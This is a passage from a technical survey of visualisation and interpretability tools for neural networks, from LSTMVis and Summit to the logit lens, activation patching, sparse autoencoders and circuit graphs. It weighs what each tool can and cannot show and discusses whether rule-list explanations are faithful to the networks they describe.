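| Network 1, description questions | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| **Network 1, average** | **0.5** | **0.5** |
| Network 2, every question | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Network 2, average** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

Network 1 separates the two kinds perfectly, while network 2 doesn't separate them at all. The misclassified questions themselves give Susan better evidence, and she could also split her subset by true class. One researcher at Facebook told Kahng and colleagues that averages were not enough. They first tried adding each neuron's variance and distribution, but other researchers warned that these might still miss patterns involving many neurons at once. The team then added a map of the inputs, which also has problems.

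### LSTMVis: passages with the same active states

After each word of a text, a recurrent network computes a new list of activations from that word and the previous list:

hₜ = RNN(xₜ, hₜ₋₁),

where xₜ represents the word at position t. An average over whole texts would hide how the list changes from word to word. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, call each number in hₜ a hidden state and draw it as a line that rises and falls along the text. Hundreds of such lines form a tangle, so the user starts from a phrase:

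1. The user marks a phrase, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold, such as 0.3.
2. The system selects the hidden states that are at or above the threshold for every word of the phrase. The user can also require them to be below it just before or after.
3. It searches the dataset for other passages, of any length, and ranks them by how many of the selected states are active throughout. Ties go to passages with fewer other active states.
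4. The 50 best matches appear one per row, with annotations such as parts of speech if the user has supplied them.

If states 4, 9 and 17 are active throughout the phrase "a little prince", a passage where states 4, 9, 17 and 30 are active ranks above one where only 4 and 9 are active.

Strobelt and colleagues first tested this on artificial text made of nested parentheses, where they knew what the network had to track. When they selected a passage four levels deep, the matches were also four levels deep. They then trained a network with 650 hidden states to predict the next word in newspaper text. Selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only other noun phrases, which started with different words. Selecting a passage that began with "has invited" returned verb phrases. The network had received no grammatical labels during training.

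The 50 best matches can't show whether the pattern holds for the rest of the text, and Strobelt and colleagues stress that the tool only provides clues. To check the pattern outside the tool, they computed the set of active states for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the data. They plotted these sets with principal component analysis (PCA), which projects data onto the directions in which it varies most, and the noun phrases separated from the verb phrases.

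This is good evidence that the states distinguish the two kinds of phrase, but it doesn't establish that the network represents noun phrases as such. In the newspaper search, the selected states stayed on from "a" to "marked" and switched off at "improvement". They may only indicate that a noun is still to come, which helps predict the next word.

The threshold also discards a lot of information. With a threshold of 0.3, values of 0.31 and 0.95 both count as active. Strongly negative values count as inactive, as do values near zero, so the search misses anything the network encodes in negative values. Strobelt and colleagues had tried starting with an overview of all the states, as the usual design rule recommends, but found few interpretable patterns in large datasets. Even their own plot becomes hard to read as a whole above about 500 states.

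### Summit: a graph for a whole class of images

Each filter in a convolutional network outputs a channel, a grid of activations that shows where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. In *Summit*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) used these channels to examine how InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, recognises a tench, a yellow-brown fish.

Summit takes all the images of a class, about 1,200 on average, and summarises them in five steps:

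1. For each image, it finds the highest activation in each channel.
2. In each layer, it goes down the list of channels from the strongest and keeps those that make up the first 3% of the total. With 500 equally active channels, this would be 15. If a few channels dominate, it keeps fewer.
3. It counts for how many images of the class it kept each channel.
4. For each channel, it finds the five channels in the previous layer that contributed most, and counts these links over all the images too.
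5. It joins the channels and links into a graph and applies Personalized PageRank, an algorithm that ranks the nodes of a graph by their weights and connections. Only the highest-ranked channels in each layer remain.

Step 4 relies on the fact that a channel is a sum of contributions from the channels before it:

Yⱼ = Σ Xᵢ ∗ Kᵢⱼ, summed over all channels i of the previous layer.

Summit measures the influence of channel i on channel j as the largest value in the grid Xᵢ ∗ Kᵢⱼ. Here Xᵢ is channel i of the previous layer, Kᵢⱼ is the part of filter j that applies to it, and ∗ means passing Kᵢⱼ across Xᵢ.

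The finished graph shows each channel as a synthetic image that activates it strongly, drawn larger if the channel was important for more images. Hovering over the synthetic image brings up ten patches of real photographs that also activate the channel. The user has to work out from these pictures what the channel detects.

The early layers of the tench graph contained no detectors for fish or water, but many for fingers, hands and people. The first detectors for fish and scales appeared in a middle layer, and they responded to the body of the fish rather than to its eyes, face or fins. The network learned these features because most of the tench photographs in the dataset show a person holding up the fish. Hohman and colleagues then looked at the lionfish, which people rarely hold because of its venomous spines. Its graph had no people detectors, but many for stripes and quills.

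Hohman and colleagues conclude that the network uses people to recognise a tench. This is plausible, but the graph alone doesn't prove it. A hand detector activates whenever there is a hand in the picture, whether or not the output depends on it. They had this problem with five channels that were strongly active for images of every class, including one that responded to the edge of the picture. The graphs wrongly marked these channels as important until the team excluded them. The links are stronger evidence, because they show people detectors feeding into a later channel for hands holding fish. But the method doesn't measure how much the output for "tench" would fall without those detectors. Showing the network a tench without a person would test this directly, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

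Using only the largest value also discards where and how often a pattern occurs. More importantly, it hides inhibition, because a channel that only lowers another channel's activation has no positive values in its grid and so will hardly ever be among the top five. For example, the graph can show that scales contributed to a fish detector, but not that fur suppressed it.

### Maps of activations and their distortions

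ActiVis includes a map in which each dot is an input, and Summit includes one in which each dot is a class. Both reduce a long list of numbers to two coordinates. ActiVis uses t-SNE, which first converts the distances between inputs into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²), summed over all k other than i.

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the activations for inputs i and j. The algorithm chooses σᵢ for each input so that all inputs have about the same effective number of neighbours, which the user sets through a parameter called perplexity. It then moves the dots until probabilities computed from their positions on the map match the original ones as closely as possible. Summit uses UMAP, a newer method that connects each point to its nearest neighbours and searches for a layout that preserves these connections. Both methods are designed to keep neighbours together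 but not to preserve distances.

Suppose two layers process the same two photographs of cats and two of dogs. The numbers are invented, with 2σ² = 10.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance between the two cats, or the two dogs | 1 | 31.6 |
| Distance between a cat and a dog | 5 | 32.0 |
| A cat's probability for the other cat | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| A cat's probability for each dog | 0.08 | 0.08 |

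Layer A puts the cats close together and far from the dogs. In layer B, all four photographs are almost equally far apart. Yet t-SNE can draw the same map for both, with two clear pairs, because the squared distances in layer B are those in layer A plus 1,000. Adding 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of t-SNE's similarity formula by the same factor, exp(−1000/2σ²), which cancels out whatever σ is.

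Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that for every t-SNE map with well-separated clusters, there is a dataset with barely separated clusters that produces the same map. They constructed such a dataset to match the map of real genetic data from 2,638 cells. UMAP's map of the constructed data also looked much like its map of the original, although the clusters moved.

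The map of layer B is partly right, since each cat's nearest neighbour is the other cat. Ignoring a constant can even help, because random noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues note that t-SNE may filter out this noise. But a developer can't tell from the map whether the layer separates cats from dogs by a wide margin or a tiny one.

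t-SNE plots of ordinary data can also mislead. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, made three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At low perplexities the clusters looked equally far apart. A perplexity of 50 showed the distances well, but none of the values they tried did so with 200 points per cluster. In other tests, a cluster ten times as spread out as its neighbour looked about the same size, and random noise formed distinct clumps at a perplexity of 2. *t-viSNE* (2020) presents a tool that restores some of the information these plots lose, for example by colouring each point by the density of the original data around it.

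Such warnings have had limited effect. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 visual analytics papers, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. They consider both methods suitable for finding clusters and neighbours, but not for comparing distances or densities or for judging how well classes are separated. Many papers still used them for these purposes, and 44% gave no reason for their choice of method. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) also found that analysts commonly interpret distances between clusters on maps that don't preserve those distances.

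Developers often want to see class separation in a map of activations. According to Jeon and colleagues, t-SNE and UMAP show fairly well whether classes mix but exaggerate the gaps between them. Susan therefore has some reason to suspect misclassifications when she sees overlapping classes in ActiVis, but a developer who sees wide gaps has much less reason to conclude that the network will rarely confuse the classes.

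Studies disagree about which projection method best reveals unusual inputs. Jeon and colleagues recommend t-SNE and UMAP for finding outliers, citing a user study in which they worked better than PCA. But when Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. They also proved that t-SNE can never place a point extremely far from all the others. A developer looking for inputs with unusual activations should therefore not rely on t-SNE alone.

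Users can partly check Summit's map against the list beside it, which sorts classes by their similarity to the selected one. Summit computes this similarity from the original channel counts. Hohman and colleagues found that the class "horsecart" was close to machines such as harvesters in the early layers, to animals such as bison in the middle layers, and to machines again at the end. UMAP is designed to preserve neighbour relationships like these, and users can confirm them from the list without the map.

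### HOLE: clusters from the original distances

*HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) avoids the problem by finding clusters before drawing anything. It links any two inputs whose activations are closer than a threshold ε and treats linked inputs as one group. As it raises ε from zero, it records when groups merge.

With the distances in the table above, the cats in layer A join at a threshold of 1, as do the dogs, and the two groups merge at 5. In layer B, the pairs form at 31.6 and merge at 32.0. The groups last over a wide range of thresholds in layer A and a very narrow one in layer B, so the user can see the difference that t-SNE hides. (By default, HOLE uses cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of activations, but it also supports the ordinary distance used here.)

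The main display is a flow diagram in which bands coloured by true class run from left to right and join as the threshold rises. Athreya and Rosen applied it, using 200 test images, 20 from each class, to a vision transformer that classified small photographs into ten classes with 96.0% accuracy. They measured homogeneity, the share of images that are in the main group for their class. Homogeneity stayed near 0.05, the value when every image forms its own group, through the early and middle layers, then jumped to 0.77 in layer 10 and 0.87 in layer 11.

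The jump may partly come from how HOLE chooses the threshold. It picks the one with the highest value of

0.7 · purity + 0.3 · homogeneity,

where purity is the share of images that belong to the majority class of their group. If every image is on its own, purity is 1 and the score is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.715. A grouping with a purity and a homogeneity of 0.7 would score only 0.70 and lose. If the figures for each layer come from this rule, a middle layer with fairly good groups would appear to have none.

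Athreya and Rosen also compressed the network by storing each weight in 8 bits. Accuracy fell from 96.0% to 94.0%, and homogeneity in layer 10 fell from 0.71 to 0.61. They argue that measuring accuracy alone misses damage to the network's internal organisation. The groups did break up, but it is unclear how much this matters, because the network's last step can still classify images correctly when a class is split into several groups.

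HOLE also has drawbacks. Athreya and Rosen acknowledge that its groups are the same as those of single-linkage clustering, an old method that merges two groups as soon as their closest members are near enough. One ambiguous photograph can therefore join all the cats to all the dogs. HOLE also needs true labels to choose a threshold automatically. Its scatterplot draws an outline around each group, but the groups come from the original distances while PCA sets the positions of the points, so two outlines can overlap even if the groups are far apart.

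### InteractiveGNNExplainer: editing the input

Even an accurate display of activations can't separate things that always occur together. If nearly every photograph of a tench includes hands, the detectors for the tench and the hands will both be active. An edit can separate them by changing one without changing the other.

*InteractiveGNNExplainer* (Singh and Mukherjea, 2025) presents a system for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph using each node's own features and those of its neighbours. In the Cora dataset, the nodes are research papers, the links are citations, and the classes are topics. The system shows the graph, a map of the nodes' activations, and a list of the selected node's neighbours. It also runs GNNExplainer, a method that scores how important each link and feature was for a prediction. The user can add or delete nodes and links, and the system then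 runs the network again and updates every view.

In one case study, the network classified paper 1536 as "Neural Networks" when its true topic was "Theory". The paper had four neighbours, and the network had misclassified three of them in the same way. GNNExplainer gave the four links almost identical scores, between 0.73 and 0.74, so the user could not use the scores to single out a suspect link. The user deleted the link to paper 2580, one of the misclassified neighbours. The prediction for paper 1536 changed to "Theory", and its dot moved towards the other theory papers on the map.

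Deleting this link showed that the error depended on it, which looking at activations could not have established. It also showed that the network was not simply copying the true topics of a paper's neighbours, because paper 2580 was a theory paper. But Singh and Mukherjea report deleting only this link. If deleting any of the other three would also have corrected the prediction, paper 2580 had no special influence, and paper 1536 was probably just close to the boundary between the two topics. The network also averages over a node's neighbours, so removing one gives the others more weight. Deleting each link in turn would have shown whether this one mattered more than the rest.

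A user could apply the same approach to the question about the tench by covering the hands in the photographs and checking whether the network still recognised the fish. But the covered area might cause errors unrelated to the hands, because the training photographs had no such patches. Deleting a citation is less likely to cause this problem, since papers with three citations are as ordinary as papers with four. Adding a paper is riskier, because InteractiveGNNExplainer gives the new paper either the features of an existing one or all zeros, and a paper whose features are all zero may be unlike any in the training data.

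## Displays of the internal workings of language models

Most earlier displays were designed for models with a fixed set of input features or a small set of classes, and a language model has neither. RuleMatrix gives each feature its own column, but word positions can't serve as columns because the fifth word of one prompt has nothing to do with the fifth word of another. A rule list predicts one of a few classes, while Meta's Llama 3.1 models predict the next token from about 128,000 possibilities. Size is another obstacle, since the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, and its 126 layers each output 16,384 numbers per token, about two million in all. Summit could draw each channel of an image network as a picture, but nobody can draw a list of 16,384 numbers about a word in a way that shows what it means.

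A language model first splits a text into tokens, which can be parts of words. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 splits "Colosseum" into four. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its activation, and each layer in turn updates these lists. Each layer contains attention, which lets a token take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. It does this at every position in the text, but the program uses only the final position's prediction to choose a new token, which it appends to the text before running the model again.

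### Transformer Explainer: the arithmetic of one prediction

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is a website that teaches these steps to non-experts. It runs GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in the visitor's browser, so visitors can type any text and watch the model predict the next token. A diagram shows bands running from the tokens on the left, through one layer, to a list of likely next tokens on the right. Visitors can click on a part of the diagram to see the calculation behind it.

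For attention, the model computes three lists for each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token i gives to token j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d), summed over all tokens m up to i,

where d is the length of the lists. Token i then receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The display animates this in order, from the grid of products q · k to the scaling, the removal of later tokens and the final weights. GPT-2 has 12 such attention heads in each of its 12 layers, and the display shows one head at a time.

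The visitor can also change the temperature T, which sets how evenly the model spreads its probabilities. A token with score s gets a probability proportional to exp(s/T). In one example from the paper, going from a low temperature to a high one reduces the probability of the token "visualize" from 73% to 22%, while the fifth candidate, "easily", has 19% at the high temperature. By moving the slider, visitors can see that temperature, which people often describe as a control for creativity, only makes unlikely tokens more or less likely.

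The bands look like the connections in Tzeng and Ma's diagram, but their width shows the length of a list, not its importance to the prediction. A new text changes the numbers but not the layout. The site doesn't interpret the numbers, so a visitor can see that one token gives another a weight of 0.3, but not what information passed between them. The site has had more than 490,000 users, and Cho and colleagues found in a 90-person study that it taught non-experts more than a blog post or a video did. It is better suited to learning how transformers work in general than to finding out why a model wrote a particular word.

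### The logit lens: reading a layer as words

The logit lens gives a rough reading of an activation in words. It takes the calculation that the model normally performs after its last layer and applies it to an earlier one:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h)).

Here h is the activation of one token at some layer, norm rescales it, and W is the matrix that produces the model's scores, or logits. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which give the next token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

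*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) is a browser tool that lets non-experts use the logit lens on models of the size that researchers study. The models run on remote servers, and the results appear as a grid with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the most probable token, with darker shading for higher probabilities. Clicking on a cell lists its ten highest-ranked tokens and highlights the cells that could have influenced it, none of which are below it or to its right.

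Before designing the tool, Lincroft and colleagues had 13 philosophy students try the logit lens in a programming notebook. One student entered the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" to look for gender stereotypes. Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly before the model output "co", presumably the start of "copilot". An ordinary chat window would have shown only the final answer. But the student wasn't sure how to generalize from this result, and one prompt is not enough to do so. The model may also never have used the "steward" reading. Later layers can overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information the model relies on may never rank highly in the lens.

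The readings from early layers are often meaningless. One reason is that the lens assumes that all layers encode information in the same way as the last one. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the activation would change the last layer's output at the same position and at later ones, and average the results over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix J for the layer, and the new lens is

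softmax(W · norm(J · h)).

The averaging picks out words that the model could use at some point, even if it isn't about to write them. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the internals of models, gives the example of a Qwen model asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The top reading is "spiders", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. In roughly the first third of a model, the readings are mostly noise. The method covers only words that are single tokens, unless the user adds an extension. PatchLens keeps the older lens because it works on any model without preparation, while someone has to compute matrices for each model before using the newer one.

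### PatchLens: moving a state from one prompt to another

The students in the workshop wanted to change the model's states as well as read them. PatchLens lets users do so by activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 and two prompts that differ only in the landmark:

1. The user enters "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" as the source. The model answers "Paris".
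2. The user enters "The Colosseum is in the city of" as the target. The model answers "Rome".
3. In the source grid, the user clicks on the cell for "Tower" at layer 20. The lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third.
4. The user drags this cell onto the target grid, to the same layer and position. The token there is "um", the end of "Colosseum".
5. PatchLens runs the target prompt again, but at layer 20 it replaces the activation of "um" with that of "Tower". A third grid shows the result in a colour code that separates the cells the patch changed from those it couldn't reach. The model now answers "Paris".

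The target prompt has the same words in the last two runs, so the different answer must come from the copied activation. Copying that activation was enough to change the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" in this prompt. The logit lens alone couldn't have shown this, because "France" might have been present at layer 20 without affecting anything later.

Lincroft and colleagues go further and argue that the output depended on the tokens the user had read in the cell, but the patch doesn't quite show that. It copies all 8,192 numbers of the activation, not just the part that the lens decodes as "France". Those numbers may encode the Eiffel Tower, with later layers working out the city. The Jacobian lens interface allows a narrower test because it can swap the parts of an activation that belong to two chosen words and leave the rest unchanged. A user could exchange "spider" for "ant" and see whether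 the number of legs changes from eight to six. The Neuronpedia team warns that such swaps can easily be too strong for small models.

The patch also does not show that the model keeps the information only in this cell, or that the same cell matters for other prompts. Patching layer 15, or the word "is", might also have produced "Paris". Researchers therefore repeat a patch across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts. For this pair alone, covering the model's 80 layers and the nine tokens from "Col" onwards would require 720 patches. PatchLens allows only one at a time, to keep the idea clear. The user could also copy a state from a prompt about a landmark in London. If the answer changed to "London", the user could rule out that any disturbance in this cell makes the model answer "Paris" by default.

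A patch that changes nothing is harder for a beginner to interpret, because the information may lie elsewhere or the prompts may be unsuitable. For example, a prompt that ends with a complete sentence tends to produce a full stop, and an answer of several tokens shows up as a word fragment. PatchLens therefore starts users on prompts that its developers have already tried. An experiment with 61 non-experts did not establish whether PatchLens or Transformer Explainer taught people more.

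### Sparse autoencoders: splitting activations into features

The logit lens can show only information that corresponds to words the model might write. A model also has to represent properties such as whether a sentence's subject is plural or whether a text is a legal contract. Looking for one neuron per property usually fails, because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers suspect that models represent far more concepts than they have neurons.

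Suppose a layer has two neurons, and texts about plants produce the activations (1, 0), texts about loans (0.6, 0.8), and texts about football (0, 1). The first neuron is active for both plants and loans. An activation of (3, 4) could mean loans with a strength of 5, or a mixture of plants with a strength of 3 and football with a strength of 4.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to separate such mixtures. It converts an activation x into a much longer list z and then tries to reconstruct x from it:

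z = f(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂z + b₂.

The function f turns negative values into 0. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to make x̂ close to x while keeping most of z at zero, for instance by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of z. In the example, both readings reconstruct (3, 4) exactly, but the penalty is 5 for loans and 7 for the mixture, so training favours the loans reading. Researchers call each entry of z a feature, meaning a pattern inside the model rather than a column in a dataset. For Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, one set of autoencoders turns the 2,304 numbers at each layer into 16,384 features. Typically, fewer than 1% of an autoencoder's features are active at a time.

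The features have no names. To label them, a program runs a large collection of texts through the model and finds the passages that activate each feature most strongly. Another language model then uses these passages to write a short description of the feature. This label is only a guess based on examples. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, present a separate system for detecting wrong labels.

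### ConceptViz: from a concept to a feature

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and about 426,000 labelled features. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system with six views that helps researchers find the features that match a concept and test whether the match is real. The table includes the mean ratings from its user study, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| View | What the user does there | Rating |
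| --- | --- | --- |
| Concept Query | Enters a concept and refines the wording with suggestions from GPT-4o | 4.50 |
| SAE Discovery | Chooses the layer with the most matching features | 4.58 |
| Feature Explorer | Browses a map of the layer's features | 4.50 |
| Feature Details | Compares a feature's label with the texts that activate it | 4.42 |
| Input Activation | Types a text and sees which tokens activate the feature | 4.42 |
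| Output Steering | Strengthens or weakens the feature and compares the outputs | 4.58 |

The search in ConceptViz compares the query with the features' labels, using a model that turns each text into 3,072 numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. ConceptViz then ranks the layers by how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 closest labels they contain, and averages the three ranks. The map also uses the labels, which UMAP arranges in two dimensions. Neighbouring dots therefore represent features with similar labels, but those features may do quite different things in the model. A feature with a wrong label will be in the wrong place on the map and missing from the search results.

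In one example, a user searches for "plant" and accepts a longer query about cultivation and agriculture. The system points to the early layers, and in layer 4 the user finds feature 983, labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics". The Feature Details view ranks sample texts by how strongly they activate the feature and by how similar they are to its label. One text that ranks high on activation but low on similarity uses "plant" to mean a factory. The feature apparently responds to the word itself and not just to vegetation, so the label is incomplete.

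The user then steers the model, which means adding a multiple of the feature to the activations while the model writes:

h ← h + s · w,

where w is the feature's column in W₂ and s is the strength the user has chosen. For a prompt about walking into a beautiful garden, a positive s makes the text concentrate on plants and botanical words. A negative s moves it towards the surroundings and the visitor's emotions. Li and colleagues conclude that the feature is linked to both the word and its botanical meaning.

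Steering a feature provides causal evidence that a list of the texts that activate it can't. But a story about a garden is likely to mention plants anyway, so steering on that prompt gives little evidence about whether the feature also represents factories. A prompt about an industrial town would show whether the feature makes the model write about them. Steering shows the effect of raising or lowering the feature, perhaps beyond its natural range, but not how much the model relied on it for an ordinary text.

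In a second example, feature 6610 responds to the names of superheroes. When the user selects "Superman" and "Batman", the system shows other features that respond to the same tokens. One of these, 9638, is also active for Harry Potter but not for Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Chinese Monkey King. The user concludes that 6610 represents heroes in general and 9638 represents characters from entertainment franchises. The user makes good use of negative examples, but the conclusion holds only if 6610 responds to Hercules.

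Twelve computer science students with experience of research on language models rated the system, and three of them had worked on explainability. After 20 minutes of training, they had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a concept of their own. Their mean ratings were 4.67 for the workflow, 4.33 for ease of learning, 4.58 for ease of use and 4.67 for willingness to use the system again. Of the 120 ratings, four were neutral and the rest positive.

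Li and colleagues don't report which features the students chose for "negative emotions", so the ratings show that the students liked the system, but not that they found the right features. The students also didn't try another tool for comparison. One student said that steering can take several attempts to produce something meaningful, which makes it tempting to stop at the first output that fits the hypothesis.

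ConceptViz works best for users who have a concept in mind. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, designed Concept Explorer for users who don't have one. It maps the labels of 36,864 features of a small model and at first shows only representative ones. Users can select one of these to open a map of the features around it. In a region about punctuation, Marcílio-Jr and Eler found a feature specific to dashes and list markers, which a user might not have thought to search for.

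### Neuronpedia: a page for every feature

ConceptViz took its labels and example texts from Neuronpedia, a site that began as a game in which people wrote explanations for neurons. The game collected over 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. In 2024 the site became a research platform, and by November 2026 its search covered more than 50 million features and other directions in models such as Gemma, Qwen and Llama.

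Each feature has a page with its label, the texts that activate it most, and the output tokens it makes more or less likely. Visitors can test the feature on their own text, steer the model with it and link to the page. Researchers can therefore check a colleague's claim about a feature without installing anything.

The parts of a Neuronpedia page don't always agree. The page for feature 1430 in layer 53 of Gemma 3 27B has a label about web addresses that begin with "www", but the tokens the feature suppresses are mostly versions of the letter J, and those it promotes include "HAI" and "MongoClient". The feature is active on one in 20,000 tokens, and nobody has scored the label, so a visitor has to read the activating texts to decide whether to believe it. Some pages have labels from more than one model. For a feature in Llama 3.1 8B, Neuronpedia lists "lens" from one model and a description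 of camera terms, including "aperture", from another. Typing a sentence with "aperture" but not "lens" into the test field would help decide between them.

### Circuit graphs: which features led to an output

Feature pages describe features one at a time, and many features that are active in a prompt have no effect on the answer. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a library that draws a graph of the features behind a single prediction. Neuronpedia offers the same graphs to people who don't program.

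The library uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders. Besides attention, each layer of a language model contains a small feedforward network that processes each token separately. A transcoder learns to reproduce this network's output from its input, using features that are mostly zero. With the attention weights fixed at their values for the prompt, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the tokens and whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. The library can therefore calculate exactly how much each feature directly adds to another's input.

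The full graph is too dense to read, so the program keeps only the most influential nodes and links. Clicking on a node shows its inputs, its outputs, and the texts that activate it. Users can pin important nodes and group those that seem to have the same function. In one example, Gemma 2 2B continues the phrase "The keys on the cabinet", where the verb must agree with "keys" although "cabinet" is closer. One feature in the graph is active at the end of plural subjects. To test its role, the user can change its value and see whether the prediction changes. Unlike Summit's graph of a whole class, this graph covers a single prompt and includes negative contributions.

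According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), attribution graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output. Some of what they leave unexplained is grouped into error nodes, which stand for everything the transcoders couldn't reproduce. Because the method holds attention fixed, the original graphs also couldn't explain why one token attended to another. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced graphs that add nodes for attention, at first for one model with 1.7 billion weights. Clicking on one of these nodes shows which features caused the attention.

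In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examine attention heads over a wide range of texts instead of a single prompt. With this display, they found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The examples suggested that it worked for all years from 1000 to 1999, but when they tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Inferring a feature's meaning from the texts that activate it most strongly carries the same risk of overgeneralizing.

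### Which display answers which question

The displays differ in what they can answer and in what the user has to bring.

| Question | Display | What the user supplies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How does a transformer calculate the next token? | Transformer Explainer | Any short text |
| Which word is each layer closest to predicting? | PatchLens, lens grid | A prompt with a predictable one-token answer |
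| Does the answer change if this state comes from another prompt? | PatchLens, patch | Two prompts that differ in one respect |
| Which features match this concept? | ConceptViz | A concept in words |
| What activates this feature, and what does it promote? | Neuronpedia page | A feature's number or a search term |
| Which features contributed to this prediction? | Circuit graph | One prompt |

A developer whose model places the Colosseum in Paris could start with a circuit graph, which doesn't require a hypothesis. If a feature for France stood out, the developer could check on its Neuronpedia page whether the label was plausible, then lower the feature's activation to test whether the error depended on it. PatchLens could then locate where in the prompt the mistake arose, if the developer found a similar prompt that the model answered correctly. Transformer Explainer wouldn't help with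 this error, but it could teach a new colleague what the layers and positions in the other displays are.

All of these methods need access to the model's activations. Outsiders can use them on models with published weights, but for most commercial chatbots only the company that runs the model can. Anthropic's public demonstration of HeadVis is a small exception, since it includes some of the heads in Claude Haiku 3.5.

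## Whether the displayed explanation matches the network

An explanation can be clearly displayed and still be wrong. RuleMatrix draws a misleading rule with the same histograms as an accurate one, and an explanation card in explAIner looks the same whether or not the highlighted pixels influenced the output. A developer who trusts a wrong explanation may fix the wrong part of a network, and a doctor may accept a diagnosis for a reason the network never used. Sometimes the law requires the real reason for a decision. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that US lenders who turn down a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers have proposed generating these notices with explanation methods.

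### When two features move together

Fidelity compares only outputs, so it can't detect a rule list that produces the network's outputs in a different way. Suppose a hospital records whether each of 100 patients is over 60 and whether they have high blood pressure. All 50 patients over 60 have high blood pressure, and none of the others do. A network trained on these records outputs "ill" for everyone over 60 and doesn't use blood pressure. The extracted rule list is `IF high_blood_pressure = True THEN ill, ELSE healthy`, which matches the network's output for all 100 patients. At a second hospital, 40 of the 50 patients over 60 have normal blood pressure because they take medication. The rule list classifies those 40 as healthy, while the network classifies them as ill.

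| Patients | Network | Rule list | First hospital | Second hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 60, high blood pressure | ill | ill | 50 | 10 |
| Over 60, normal blood pressure | ill | healthy | 0 | 40 |
| 60 or under, normal blood pressure | healthy | healthy | 50 | 50 |
| **Fidelity** | | | **100%** | **60%** |

The rule never reflected how the network made its predictions, but it matched them perfectly until the correlation broke. A doctor who had read the rule would expect the network to stop flagging patients once drugs had lowered their blood pressure, but the network still flags all 40 of them.

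RuleMatrix can show a doctor a rule about blood pressure when the network actually relies on age. This can happen if the hospital records old age and high blood pressure as yes/no features and the two always occur together in the training data. RuleMatrix's sampler never creates a combination of yes/no values that is missing from that data, so it never runs the network on a 70-year-old with normal blood pressure. A rule about age and a rule about blood pressure then fit the samples equally well, and the doctor sees one or the other by chance. If the hospital had recorded both features as continuous numbers, the sampler's noise would have produced some older patients with normal blood pressure, and the network's outputs for them would have favoured the age rule. The doctor can also enter such a patient by hand and see that the network's output differs from the highlighted rule's, but only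 someone who already suspects the correlation is likely to try this.

For tabular data, LIME usually samples each feature independently. It would therefore create many older patients with normal blood pressure and correctly score age higher. *Regional Explanations* (2026) criticises this sampling because it ignores dependencies between features. But if the samples preserve a correlation, they can't show which of the two features the network uses. If they break it, the explanation depends on the network's outputs for patients unlike any in its training data.

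### The errors a rule list can miss

In RuleMatrix's diabetes case, the 22 rules had 91% fidelity to the network, and the network was 79% accurate. Out of every 100 women, the rules therefore disagree with the network on 9, and the network is wrong about 21. All 9 disagreements could be among the 21 errors, so the rules could misrepresent up to 43% of the network's errors, which are the cases a user most wants explained. For those 9 women, the display would explain the correct diagnosis instead of the network's wrong one.

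One more figure would settle the actual number. With two classes, exactly one side is right whenever the network and the list disagree. If k of the 9 disagreements are network errors, the list gains k correct answers and loses 9 − k, so its accuracy in percent is

79 + k − (9 − k) = 70 + 2k.

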